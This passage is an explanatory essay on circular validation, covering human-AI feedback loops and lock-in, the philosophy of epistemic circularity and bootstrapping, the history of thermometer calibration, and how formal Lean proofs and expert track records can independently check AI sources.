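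This catches mistakes that nobody would otherwise find, but people check only the labels that the model disputes. If the labellers consistently put a certain kind of marking in the wrong place, the model will learn to do the same, and the team will have no reason to look. Correcting the disputed labels will then raise the agreement between model and labels, even if the shared mistakes remain. OpenAI had a similar blind spot when it audited the problems its model had failed.

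Another interviewee worried about models training endlessly on their own data, and a third noted that synthetic examples generated from a few real ones cluster around them and miss the borderline cases. One participant, however, trusted computer-generated distances more than outdoor measurements, because the measurements were unreliable and the simulated scenes were exact. Nine of the 16 participants worked on cars or other safety-critical systems. The interviews can't show how common these practices are or how many errors get through.

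The loop can also be hard to notice. In earlier interviews reported in *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025), practitioners described using models to write test cases and to score other models' answers. Several did not at first think of those scores as synthetic data, or as data at all. A team that doesn't count the scores as data is unlikely to record which model produced them, and later users may not know that the scores need an independent check.

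### Users who learn from an AI that learns from them

People can form a similar loop with an AI even if no one publishes anything. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop can end in lock-in, where a group holds a false belief that new evidence no longer corrects.

Their mathematical model has *N* participants, one AI and *N* − 1 users, who all want to know the same quantity, such as the depth of a river. At each step, every participant takes a new measurement with some random error. The AI and each user also learn each other's current beliefs, but the users don't talk to each other. The AI gives each user's belief a weight *L*₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight *L*₂. A weight of 1 means counting the other's evidence as much as one's own, and a weight of 0.1 means counting it a tenth as much.

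Everyone mistakenly treats what they hear as new evidence, even though part of what the AI tells a user is that user's own earlier opinion.

Suppose one user's measurement counts as one unit of evidence. The AI learns of it through the user's belief and counts it as *L*₁ units. Each of the *N* − 1 users then hears from the AI and counts it as *L*₁ × *L*₂ units. After one round trip, the users together have added (*N* − 1) × *L*₁ × *L*₂ units to the original one, although nobody has made a new measurement. The next round trip adds that amount multiplied by the same factor, so the second addition can be larger or smaller than the first.

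If the factor is below 1, the echoes fade. With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, the factor is 0.81, and the users count the measurement at most about 5.3 times in total. If the factor is above 1, each echo is larger than the one before, so the total grows exponentially. With both weights at 0.11, the factor is 1.21, and after 50 round trips the users count the measurement about 79,000 times. Fresh evidence grows only linearly, because each participant adds one measurement per step. A measurement someone takes after 50 round trips counts only once at first, so it can hardly change anyone's mind.

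The threshold is therefore

(*N* − 1) × *L*₁ × *L*₂ = 1.

With 100 users, the group reaches the threshold when both weights are 0.1, so a little trust is enough. Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold the group almost surely settles on a wrong value, while at or below it the group approaches the truth. In their simulations, a group exactly at the threshold moved towards the truth but became overconfident.

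The theorem as printed can't be right, because its symbol stands for a participant's private belief, the average of that person's own measurements. That average approaches the true value however much the participants trust one another. The proof concerns the combined beliefs, which include what participants have heard from others, and the result makes sense for those.

A "wrong" final estimate can be only slightly wrong. With 100 users and both weights at 0.11, the typical final error under the model's equations is about 3% of the error of a single measurement, which is as accurate as the average of about 1,260 independent measurements. However, the group becomes ever more certain and stops improving. This would matter more if the early measurements were biased, if the river later changed, or if the weights were much higher, which would make the group rely on fewer measurements.

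It is also unclear whether real groups cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues do not measure the two weights, and they acknowledge that people give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI gives all the users together no more weight than it gives its own evidence, *L*₁ is at most 1/(*N* − 1) and the factor is at most *L*₂, so lock-in requires users to trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

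Circular validation could push a group over the threshold by raising *L*₂. Suppose there are 100 users and both weights start at 0.09, so the factor is 0.81, below the threshold of 1. The users notice that the AI usually agrees with what other people think, not realising that those people learned it from the AI, and raise *L*₂ to 0.13. This raises the factor to 1.17. Qiu and colleagues keep the weights fixed in their basic model, but they also prove that lock-in still occurs when the weights change slowly, if the factor stays above 1 by some margin.

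### Simulated users and real ones

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which language models played the people. They gave 100 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano opinions on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether a declining population is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert, who read the group's opinions and stated a view. Each simulated person then heard this view and updated their opinion. On all four topics, the group's opinions converged to around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

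The simulated people had instructions to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex, which probably contributed to the extreme results. The simulation introduced no new evidence, and most of its topics have no checkable answer, so it couldn't test whether a group keeps a false belief when the facts contradict it. The participants were also copies of one model, and copies may agree with each other more readily than people do. The simulation does show that a group can converge on the views of an expert who knows nothing beyond what the group believes.

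For evidence about real people, Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on ideas about morality, politics or religion. If users and models reinforce each other's views, this variety should fall over time. It should also start falling faster when OpenAI replaces a model with a version trained on more recent human data.

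Among people using GPT-4, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas fell over the year, as predicted, but it rose among people using GPT-3.5. Across ideas of every kind, variety fell for both groups.

The dates when the website switched to a new version fit the prediction better. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches, although other measures gave weaker or conflicting results for one switch. Qiu and colleagues also tracked how each of the most active 1% of users changed over time. All six versions of this analysis pointed to a loss of variety after new releases, but only two were statistically significant.

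Something else may have changed at the same time, and Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred. A narrower range of ideas also doesn't mean that users have adopted a false belief. Someone may raise fewer political topics with a chatbot because they have found it better at fixing spreadsheets. The WildChat data are a reason to run a proper experiment. A company could run one by randomly assigning users to different versions of its chatbot.

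### Counting one report many times

The model depends on people failing to notice that several reports share an origin, and experiments without AI suggest that this is common. In a 2019 study by Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann, participants estimated a number from several reports that partly repeated the same underlying signal. Many treated the reports as independent, which pulled their estimates too far towards the shared signal. In another 2019 study, by Sami Yousif and colleagues, people read several news articles that supported the same claim. They found the claim about as convincing when all the articles relied on one original source as when each had its own.

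Treating repeated reports as independent can cause a large error. Suppose a witness is right 80% of the time and readers start out undecided. One statement from the witness should give them odds of 4 to 1 that the statement is true. If four newspapers repeat it and a reader treats all five reports as independent, the odds become 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1.

An AI model can make this mistake too, and training can reduce it. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, sets of reports about yes/no questions, such as whether a valve is open. Each report stated whether it contained a new observation or passed on an earlier one. They trained the models on groups of related cases. If two cases differed only in how often an observation was repeated, the model had to give the same answer to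 both. If one case contained a new observation, the model's confidence had to change by the right amount, however many repetitions came before it.

Compared with ordinary training on the correct probabilities, the new method reduced the models' errors in responding to new evidence by 41% for Qwen and 44% for Phi. After eight repetitions of old evidence, Qwen's answers drifted 91% less and Phi's 89% less. Qwen's typical drift would move a 50% belief to about 73% with ordinary training, but only to about 52% with the new method.

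These models still responded to new observations about as well as before, so they did not avoid drifting by ignoring all input. They also did better in a simulated conversation where people repeated the model's claims more often when it sounded more confident.

The main limitation is that the researchers supplied the correct origin of every report. A chatbot that finds five web pages making the same claim usually isn't given their origins. It would first have to work out who copied whom, as Dong and colleagues tried to do from shared mistakes. The tests also used artificial cases and small models. Part of the improvement may have come from the new method giving each model more versions of each case to learn from.

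### What pulls the other way

Qiu and colleagues write that fact-checking by users and abilities that an AI acquires independently of people could counteract lock-in, but they leave open how strong these forces are. The model gives some idea of what each force would have to do.

Fact-checking helps if it leads people to stop counting the AI's opinion as evidence. With 100 users and both weights at 0.11, the factor is 1.21. If 18 users check the river for themselves and give the AI no weight, the factor falls to about 0.99, just below the threshold. Recovery would be slow because the old echoes would lose less than 1% of their weight on each round trip. Recovery would be much faster if most users did the same, or if the AI stopped learning from opinions it had shaped.

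Independent evidence doesn't automatically break the loop. In the model, the AI takes its own measurement at every step, but the group still locks in because those measurements add up linearly while the echoes grow exponentially. To prevent lock-in, the evidence has to reduce how much the AI relies on its users. If it halved *L*₁, from 0.11 to 0.055, the factor would fall from 1.21 to about 0.61.

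Some evidence also carries far more weight than one more noisy measurement. A program passes or fails a well-designed test, and a proof-checking program accepts or rejects a proof, regardless of how many people believe the result. For code and proofs, developers can therefore train a model on its own answers and keep only those that pass. *SynthSentry* cites work in which this kind of check restored the improvement that models normally get from more data. No such test exists for a question like whether a late judge should have retired earlier, which is one of the topics in Qiu and colleagues' simulation.

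## Whether a source can vouch for its own reliability

People who commit circular validation usually don't notice it. Philosophers have studied cases where the circularity is obvious, and they still disagree about whether it does any harm.

In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure the news is true. The copies would match whether or not it was.

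Wittgenstein describes a traveller who isn't sure he remembers a train's departure time correctly and checks it by picturing the page of the timetable. He objects that this helps only if the pictured page is correct. If nothing could test the picture, it can't confirm the remembered time, because "justification consists in appealing to something independent".

The extra copies have some use, because a second copy would reveal printing errors in the first, such as a smudged figure or a missing page. But comparing them wouldn't show whether the reporting is accurate.

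### Alston's track record for perception

Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) named the general problem. An argument is epistemically circular if it defends the reliability of a source of belief using premises from that source.

Alston's main example is sense perception. Someone looks out of the window and believes there is a goldfinch outside. A checker looks too, sees the goldfinch, and records a success for perception. After many such checks, 97% of them successes, the checker concludes that perception is reliable. But the checker used perception to score every item. Photographs wouldn't make the check independent, because someone has to look at them. Nor would successful predictions based on perception, because we find out whether they came true by looking.

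This differs from logical circularity, in which the conclusion is one of the premises. The checker's premises are about goldfinches and trees, and none states that perception is reliable, but the checker assumes it in practice by trusting each look.

Alston nevertheless argues that the track record can justify the conclusion. His argument depends on the principle that a person is justified in believing what perception presents as true unless they have a strong reason to think otherwise. On this principle, a person can justifiably believe there is a goldfinch without first establishing that perception is reliable. The checker's premises are therefore justified, and the checker can reach the conclusion from them by ordinary induction.

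The argument can't persuade someone who really doubts perception, because that person would reject its premises too. It can still help someone who relies on their eyes every day but has begun to wonder, as Descartes did, whether they have good reason to.

### The fuel gauge

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a case that makes this conclusion hard to accept. His target was reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows that the process is reliable. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out the case. A driver called Roxanne has a fuel gauge that is in fact reliable, but she has no reason to think that it is or that it isn't. She reasons as follows:

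1. She looks at the gauge and sees that it reads "full".
2. She believes that the tank is full.
3. She combines the two beliefs and concludes that the gauge was right this time.
4. She does the same on many other days, with whatever reading the gauge gives.
5. She concludes from this perfect record that the gauge is reliable.

According to reliabilism, Roxanne's belief about the tank is justified because the gauge is reliable, and her belief about the reading is justified because her eyesight is reliable. The remaining steps are simple deduction and induction. Yet she has never looked in the tank, so in the copying model her record of its contents has a copied share of 1.

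Vogel called this procedure bootstrapping. Titelbaum shows that the problem remains even without the induction in step 5. Suppose Roxanne knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. If she concludes from a single reading that the gauge was right this time, it follows that the gauge is reliable. This version relies only on closure, the principle that a person who is justified in believing some claims is also justified in believing whatever follows from them.

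In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the same problem affects any theory, not just reliabilism, on which a source can give people knowledge before they know it is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* gives the example of evidentialism, which bases knowledge on evidence. If the gauge's reading is enough evidence for Roxanne to know that the tank is full, even though she doesn't know that the gauge is reliable, she can bootstrap as before. Alston's principle about perception allows the same bootstrapping with eyesight.

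### A test that cannot go badly

Titelbaum traces what is wrong to an old idea, that an investigation can't support a claim unless it could also have undermined it. Roxanne knows before she starts that she will find a match every time. If reliabilism is true, and she knows that too, she is conducting what Titelbaum calls a no-lose investigation. An investigation of a claim is no-lose if it meets three conditions:

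- Beforehand, the investigator isn't justified in believing the claim.
- The investigator knows that the investigation won't justify believing the claim to be false.
- The investigator knows that if the claim is true, the investigation will justify believing it.

Titelbaum illustrates this with a king who has heard, from an unreliable source, that the jester Giacomo is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo to tell the court about his conquests, with true stories if the rumour is true and convincing inventions if it is false. Giacomo will obey, because the penalty for disobedience is death. The rumour is true, and so is every story he tells. But it would be absurd if the stories gave the king better grounds for believing the rumour, because he ordered them himself.

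Probability theory leads to the same conclusion. Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Roxanne is certain to find a match whether or not the gauge works, so even a thousand matches don't change the odds that it does. Suppose she checked the gauge against a dipstick instead, and that a broken gauge would point at random to one of five marks. A match would then be certain if the gauge worked and have a 20% chance if it didn't. Starting from even odds, one match would make the odds 5 to 1 that the gauge works, and three would make them 125 to 1. A single mismatch would show that the gauge doesn't always work, provided she read the dipstick correctly.

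Vogel had considered this diagnosis and rejected it, on the grounds that whatever process leads people to believe they are conscious could never lead them to believe they aren't, yet nobody considers it defective for that reason. Titelbaum replies that consciousness fails the first condition. Anyone able to know anything is already justified in believing that they are conscious, so there is no earlier time at which they lacked that justification. This seems right, so Vogel's example doesn't refute the diagnosis.

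The more serious objection is that ruling out no-lose investigations may require giving up a view that many philosophers defend. Titelbaum argues, without claiming a full proof, that anyone who wants to avoid both such investigations and outright scepticism has to reject either closure or externalism, the view that what justifies a belief can be something the believer is unaware of. James Van Cleve has argued that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to scepticism, so a philosopher who finds scepticism worse may decide to accept Roxanne's reasoning.

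The mistake may come before the test. David Barnett argues that it is illegitimate to rely on a questionable source about anything, and that relying on it about its own reliability is only a special case. On this view, Roxanne goes wrong in step 2, when she believes that the tank is full.

### Grounds for trust must come first

If the mistake is in step 2, the obvious fix is to require people to have grounds for trusting the gauge before they rely on it. Cohen calls this kind of requirement the KR principle: a source can give someone knowledge only if that person knows the source is reliable.

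As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the KR principle stops Roxanne from bootstrapping only if it requires her to know that the gauge is reliable before she can use it to gain knowledge about the tank. Coherentists hold that beliefs become justified together, once they fit into a sufficiently coherent whole, so they can accept the principle as stated and still let her bootstrap. Her beliefs about the tank and the gauge would become knowledge together, only at the end, but she would have reached them by the same steps.

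The strengthened principle is sensible advice about fuel gauges, and Roxanne can follow it by borrowing a dipstick. Applying it to every source causes a problem. To trust the dipstick she has to trust her eyes, and to trust her eyes she needs another source she already knows is reliable. Nobody has an endless supply of sources, so she eventually returns to one she has already used. The principle forbids that, so it implies that nobody knows anything. The ancient Greek sceptics used much the same argument, now called the problem of the criterion.

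Cohen didn't accept that result. In *Easy knowledge* (2005), Peter Markie notes that Cohen's own solutions still allow some knowledge to come before any knowledge of reliability, and he offers less demanding alternatives.

Crispin Wright tried to keep the requirement while stopping the regress. In his view, people are entitled to assume that perception is reliable without evidence, because they couldn't investigate anything otherwise. This entitlement doesn't cover fuel gauges, so Roxanne still needs evidence that hers is reliable. Duncan Pritchard pointed out that this argument seems to defend trusting perception as a practical necessity but gives no reason to think that perception is accurate.

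### When nobody doubted the source

Michael Bergmann distinguished malignant from benign circularity in 2004. Someone who doubts their colour vision can't remove the doubt by using beliefs they formed by looking at colours, because the doubt undermines all of those beliefs. If they had never doubted it, those beliefs would still be justified, and a benign circular argument could use them as premises.

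Bergmann's account explains why circular arguments are useless against sceptics and why people don't feel foolish for trusting their own memories. But Roxanne doesn't doubt her gauge, even though she doesn't know whether it is reliable, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the account still lets her find out too easily.

A defender could answer that Roxanne does have a relevant doubt. On Bergmann's account, someone who has considered whether a source is reliable and suspended judgement is in the same position as someone who distrusts it, and anyone who sets out to test a gauge has presumably considered the question. This gives the right verdict on Roxanne. But suppose another driver keeps the same log out of habit, without ever wondering about the gauge, then one day notices the unbroken run of matches and concludes that the gauge is reliable. The account treats this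 driver's conclusion more favourably than Roxanne's, which is strange, because the driver's log is no better than hers and never having wondered about the gauge doesn't seem to improve it.

### Sources that nothing else can check

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that using reason to prove that reason is reliable is like asking a man whether he is honest. An honest man and a liar would both say yes. Reid still held that our faculties are reliable, but as a first principle that we know directly and don't infer from anything else.

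Alston calls a source basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from that source. Perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are probably all basic. Steup (2013), in *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?*, argues that nobody can defend the reliability of memory without using memory. If circular support were always worthless, we would have no support for trusting the sources that everything else depends on.

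Even so, Alston accepts that a person who is justified in trusting perception can't defend that trust and then defend every premise used in the defence. Anyone who tries will soon have to use the reliability of perception as an explicit premise, and the argument then becomes logically circular. Alston compares this to tying things down with rope. We can secure any belief as firmly as we like, but we can't also secure the rope that holds it, the rope that holds that rope, and so on.

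The best objection to circular support for basic sources comes from a later book by Alston himself (1993), quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A crystal-ball gazer could offer the same argument, since if gazing is reliable, its track record, as judged by more gazing, will show that it is. We ask whether a source is reliable because we want to tell good sources from bad ones, and an argument that can be made for both doesn't help us do that. Alston fell back on practical rationality, arguing that it makes sense to keep using our most firmly rooted ways of forming beliefs because we have no alternative to them. Lammenranta, in *Circularity and Stability*, argues that this doesn't let us judge our sources without presupposing that they are reliable. A sceptic can also agree that it is practical to trust our eyes and still ask whether what we see is true.

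The argument from necessity justifies circular support only where no other support exists. It doesn't help Roxanne, because a fuel gauge isn't a basic source and she could check it with a dipstick. Wittgenstein's reader could likewise ask a witness or buy a rival newspaper. People can independently check most of the instruments, witnesses and reference works they rely on.

The dispute is unresolved. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) presents the difficulty as two questions in tension: how could a way of forming beliefs certify itself, and if it is legitimate, why shouldn't people be able to use it for that?

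### Thermometers without a known temperature

Some sources can fail a test that uses only their own reports. If Roxanne's car stands in the garage for three days and the gauge reads full, then a quarter, then full again, something is wrong with the gauge. Titelbaum had to rule this out by supposing that her brother might drive the car or add fuel before each reading, so that no pattern of readings could show that the gauge was faulty. Alvin Goldman similarly argued that people would notice many contradictions if their vision failed at random, but that everything might look normal if it failed systematically.

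The history of the thermometer, which the philosopher Hasok Chang tells in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), shows how much such a self-check can establish. By the late eighteenth century, instrument makers could mark the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer and divide the space between them evenly. But thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings between those points. According to NYU lecture notes on the book, when a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, an alcohol thermometer read 44 and a water thermometer read 26.

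To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, an experimenter would have to compare each liquid's expansion with the true temperature. But only a thermometer could measure temperature precisely, and nobody knew which thermometers were accurate.

The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tried to get around this problem by testing thermometers in mixtures of hot and cold water. Equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should end up halfway between the two, at 40 degrees on De Luc's scale, where water boiled at 80. The mercury thermometer came closest, at 38.6, while the alcohol thermometer read 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2. But the calculation assumed that it takes the same amount of heat to warm water by one degree at any temperature, and checking that would have required a trustworthy thermometer. The chemist John Dalton objected that the mixtures proved little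 until somebody had settled this question.

In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault used a more modest test. If a type of thermometer gives the true temperature, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other. Regnault therefore built several of each type, changed a detail that shouldn't matter, and compared the readings. For mercury thermometers, he changed the kind of glass. The table lists readings in degrees Celsius, with an air thermometer as the common reference.

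| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

Regnault tested air thermometers by varying the density of the air inside them. Two instruments never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to about 340 degrees, although one had only about three-quarters of the other's air pressure at freezing point. He concluded that only the air thermometer deserved confidence at high temperatures.

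Unlike Roxanne's procedure, this test could give a negative result, and it did for mercury. Two thermometers that read 360.5 and 354 in the same conditions can't both be right. Even this inference assumes what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has only one value in a given situation. According to NYU, Chang holds that neither logic nor experience can justify this principle, but that people can't take a quantity seriously as real without it.

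Despite this failure, mercury thermometers made with one particular kind of glass might have given the true temperature. But a scientist couldn't have used the test to decide which kind of glass to choose.

Passing the test proves still less, because instruments can agree with each other and all be wrong. A thermometer whose reading was always the true temperature squared, divided by 100, would correctly read 0 at freezing point and 100 at boiling point, but it would read 25 when the true temperature was 50. Thermometers of this kind would all agree, so comparing them would not reveal the error. Air thermometers could have had a shared fault of this sort. Granados Mateo (2026) writes in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that Regnault had shown the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, not that it was correct. The statistical methods for judging two imperfect tests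 have the same limit, since a shared error can look just like accuracy.

How much the agreement shows depends on what the experimenter varied. If Regnault had compared a dozen identical air thermometers, the test could only have caught a badly made one. Regnault varied the density of the air, which ruled out errors that depend on density but not errors that come from air itself. Regnault also compared air with another gas, and by about 320 degrees the two differed by almost 3 degrees. If the thermometers for each gas had agreed with each other at every density, both gases would have passed the test, leaving no way to choose between them.

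Regnault's apparatus used mercury thermometers, which the same experiments had discredited, to measure the temperature of the air in its thin connecting tubes. The tubes held so little air that an error there would have barely affected the result, and mercury and air thermometers agreed well at the moderate temperatures involved. The test also compared only the final readings, so it could still expose a fault however Regnault had arrived at them.

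Agreement between instruments that work in different ways is better evidence, because they are less likely to share an error. Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and an electrical device made of bismuth and copper. All of them gave about −40 degrees. Nobody had shown that any of the three was accurate at such a low temperature, but unrelated faults would have produced the same number only by coincidence.

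Scientists sometimes had no better-established method to check a measurement against. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank in them. Chang, quoted by NYU, judged that the methods Wedgwood's critics preferred were as poorly established as the clay, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

Chang calls the way out epistemic iteration. Scientists start from a standard they can't yet justify, use it to learn more, and then correct the standard with what they have learned. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, redefined temperature using the theory of heat engines instead of the expansion of any particular substance. He and James Joule then did experiments that helped connect this definition to real gas thermometers. They still relied on assumptions, but they stated them clearly enough for later scientists to correct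 them.

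## Whether reputation can still track accuracy

Regnault could build another thermometer when he doubted the ones he had. Someone who doubts a chatbot or an encyclopedia usually just looks things up, which makes the following sceptical argument hard to dismiss:

1. People learn how accurate a source is only by comparing it with a record.
2. The record comes increasingly from the source.
3. People can't tell which entries do.

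The sceptic concludes that the source's reputation ceases to carry information about its accuracy.

The sceptic's conclusion goes too far even if all three premises are true. In the copying formula, agreement is unrelated to accuracy only when the copied share, *c*, is 1. Below that, a more accurate source still scores higher, but a checker who doesn't know *c* can't calculate the source's accuracy from its score. Even a rough upper limit on *c* would help. If a source scores 0.93, independent entries are right 95% of the time, and the checker knows that at most half of the record copies the source, then the checker can conclude that the source's accuracy is between 0.90 and 0.98. The sceptic's argument therefore requires a copied share that is both large and unknown.

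### Claims that events settle

People can also check a source's accuracy against events they observe themselves, without relying on records. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a prediction that an eclipse of the sun will occur in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only someone with an astronomer's training can judge this claim today, but ordinary people will be able to judge it on the day. Goldman calls a claim esoteric while only experts can judge it and exoteric once laypeople can. If someone keeps making esoteric claims that turn out to be right, laypeople can later recognise that person's expertise without acquiring it themselves. Copying can't interfere with this check, because an encyclopedia entry doesn't affect whether an eclipse occurs.

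Subjects differ a great deal in how soon such an outcome arrives and how clear it is.

| Claim | What settles it | How soon | What can blur the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| This program does the job | Running it | Seconds to hours | Tests that miss faults or reject good solutions |
| This will happen by a certain date | The event | Days to years | Vague wording, or a forecast that changes the event |
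| This treatment will help | The patient's recovery | Days to decades | Many patients recover anyway |
| This long-dead mayor won a medal | Usually nothing | Perhaps never | Lost or copied documents |

Clear feedback matters as much as fast feedback. Suppose a correct program always passes a certain test and a faulty one passes it 1% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the program is correct by 100. Suppose also that 80% of people with a cold recover within a week untreated, and that a good remedy would raise this to 95%. One recovery multiplies the odds that the remedy works by only about 1.2, and ten recoveries in a row by less than 6. Goldman allows for this by judging a treatment on whether treated patients recover faster than untreated ones, which one patient can't check alone.

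Claims about biography and obscure history often have no later outcome to check them against. Adair was alive to deny winning the award that Grok attributed to him. If Grok had invented an award for a journalist who died in 1890, a surviving letter or list of prizewinners might contradict it, but somebody would have to look for that evidence.

Even when events settle a claim, most people learn the outcome from someone else. A reader who looks up in an encyclopedia whether a forecast came true is again comparing a source with a record. Weather forecasters avoid this by checking their forecasts against readings from buoys and other instruments that their model didn't influence.

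A reputation can also spread beyond the subject in which the source earned it. A chatbot that writes working programs deserves a reputation for programming, but that is weak evidence that it gets the lives of minor politicians right.

### A proof checked in Lean

Mathematical proofs used to be slow to check. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, the argument eventually ran to more than 500 pages and was not formally verified until November 2026. A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs and a program that checks them.

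Checking a proof can now take much less time. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and they had a Lean version the next day. OpenAI announced the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Unlike an AI judge, which might overlook a mistake it would have made itself, Lean applies fixed rules to each step, no matter who wrote the proof or how many web pages repeat the conclusion.

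Lean can't tell whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, though. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the interval from 0 to 1, for example, the function's graph has a highest point. Lean accepts three versions of this statement as well formed, but only one of them is right:

- The correct version states that the set contains a point where the function is at least as high as at every other point.
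- Another version omits the condition that the set isn't empty. This makes it false, because an empty set has no points at all.
- A third version states that for every point, there is some point where the function is at least as high. This is trivially true, because each point is as high as itself.

A model could prove the third version in a line or two, and Lean would correctly accept the proof. Anyone who believed that the model had proved the theorem would be mistaken.

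Models have often made mistakes of this kind. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had an AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 87% of the translations as well formed. Human reviewers found that at least 24% of the 227 were well formed but did not match the meaning of the textbook statement. Newer models make far fewer of these errors, but some still appear in published work. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LeanReviewBench*, point to an OpenAI paper whose theorem requires a two-dimensional complex, a shape built from triangles. The Lean version leaves out that requirement, as OpenAI acknowledges in its notes.

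Someone therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. Qiu, Shen and colleagues mention a project on Brownian motion, the random movement of small particles, whose main theorem depends on 227 pieces of formal code. A tool narrows these down to 14 that a person should read for their meaning. Even so, people can fall behind on this reading. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed the 372 results that OpenAI had released four days earlier. Of these, 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

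Using another model to check whether a formal statement matches its original makes the validation circular again. Qiu, Shen and colleagues tested six models on this task in 197 cases, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed with the reference labels 83% of the time. But another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, had proposed those labels, and a person reviewed only the cases where its label was uncertain. If the two models share errors, the 83% overstates GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy.

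It is safer to settle the formal statement of a problem before anyone has a proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection, started at Google DeepMind, of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open problems. When OpenAI proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, its Lean proof used the collection's existing statement with only technical changes. This kept OpenAI from choosing a statement that was easier to prove.

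The collection has its own mistakes. Its contributors have fixed 291 statements that did not match their intended meaning. Google DeepMind's proving program, AlphaProof, regularly tries to prove or disprove the statements, and people who inspect its successes mostly find that the statements were faulty. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, but most recent contributors have used AI tools, and reviewers increasingly use them too.

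A formal proof can also show that the record is wrong. In *Transformation*, Kakaes describes a 1947 problem about whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, a consistent way of labelling its points with complex numbers. An influential 1996 paper asserted that it does not. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, found that it does, and Boris Alexeev of OpenAI formally proved a version of the result, using the statement already in the Formal Conjectures collection. A checker who compared Claude's answer with the literature would have marked it wrong.

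Lean's approval covers only the claims it has checked. In early December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space that is topologically but not smoothly equivalent to the four-dimensional sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof that at least one such space exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The six accompanying papers also claim that infinitely many exist, which the Lean proof doesn't cover.

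### Goldman's evidence for choosing an expert

Most claims have no proof checker, so laypeople have to judge the source in other ways. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence for choosing between two experts who disagree: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, how people who assess experts rate them, their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman was writing about people, but the same evidence can help someone choose between a chatbot and an encyclopedia.

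The number of experts who agree is the evidence that a shared record weakens most. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Counting the followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's word, and this can be true even of followers who sometimes disagree with the guru. A second opinion adds evidence only if it is more likely to match the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Suppose a website repeats 40% of a chatbot's claims, chosen without regard to whether they are true. Finding a claim there adds no evidence that it is true, even though the site omits most of the chatbot's claims. If the site instead repeated 60% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, finding a claim there would triple the odds that it was true.

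Credentials have the same weakness. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because an institution certifies people who have learned its methods and accept what it considers the basic facts. A high benchmark score is a credential of this kind, and it is weak evidence of accuracy if a similar model wrote the answer key.

Arguments can still help a layperson who can follow each step. For one who can't, Goldman allows that an expert who answers every objection is more likely to know the subject than a rival who leaves some unanswered. But Goldman warns against being impressed by quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give them too. Chatbots give such replies whether they are right or wrong.

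Evidence about a source's interests is the least affected, because it doesn't depend on what the record contains. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Readers who know who sponsored a report can allow for this. But knowing a source's interests doesn't tell them how accurate it is, and many errors, apparently including the award credited to Adair, serve nobody's interests.

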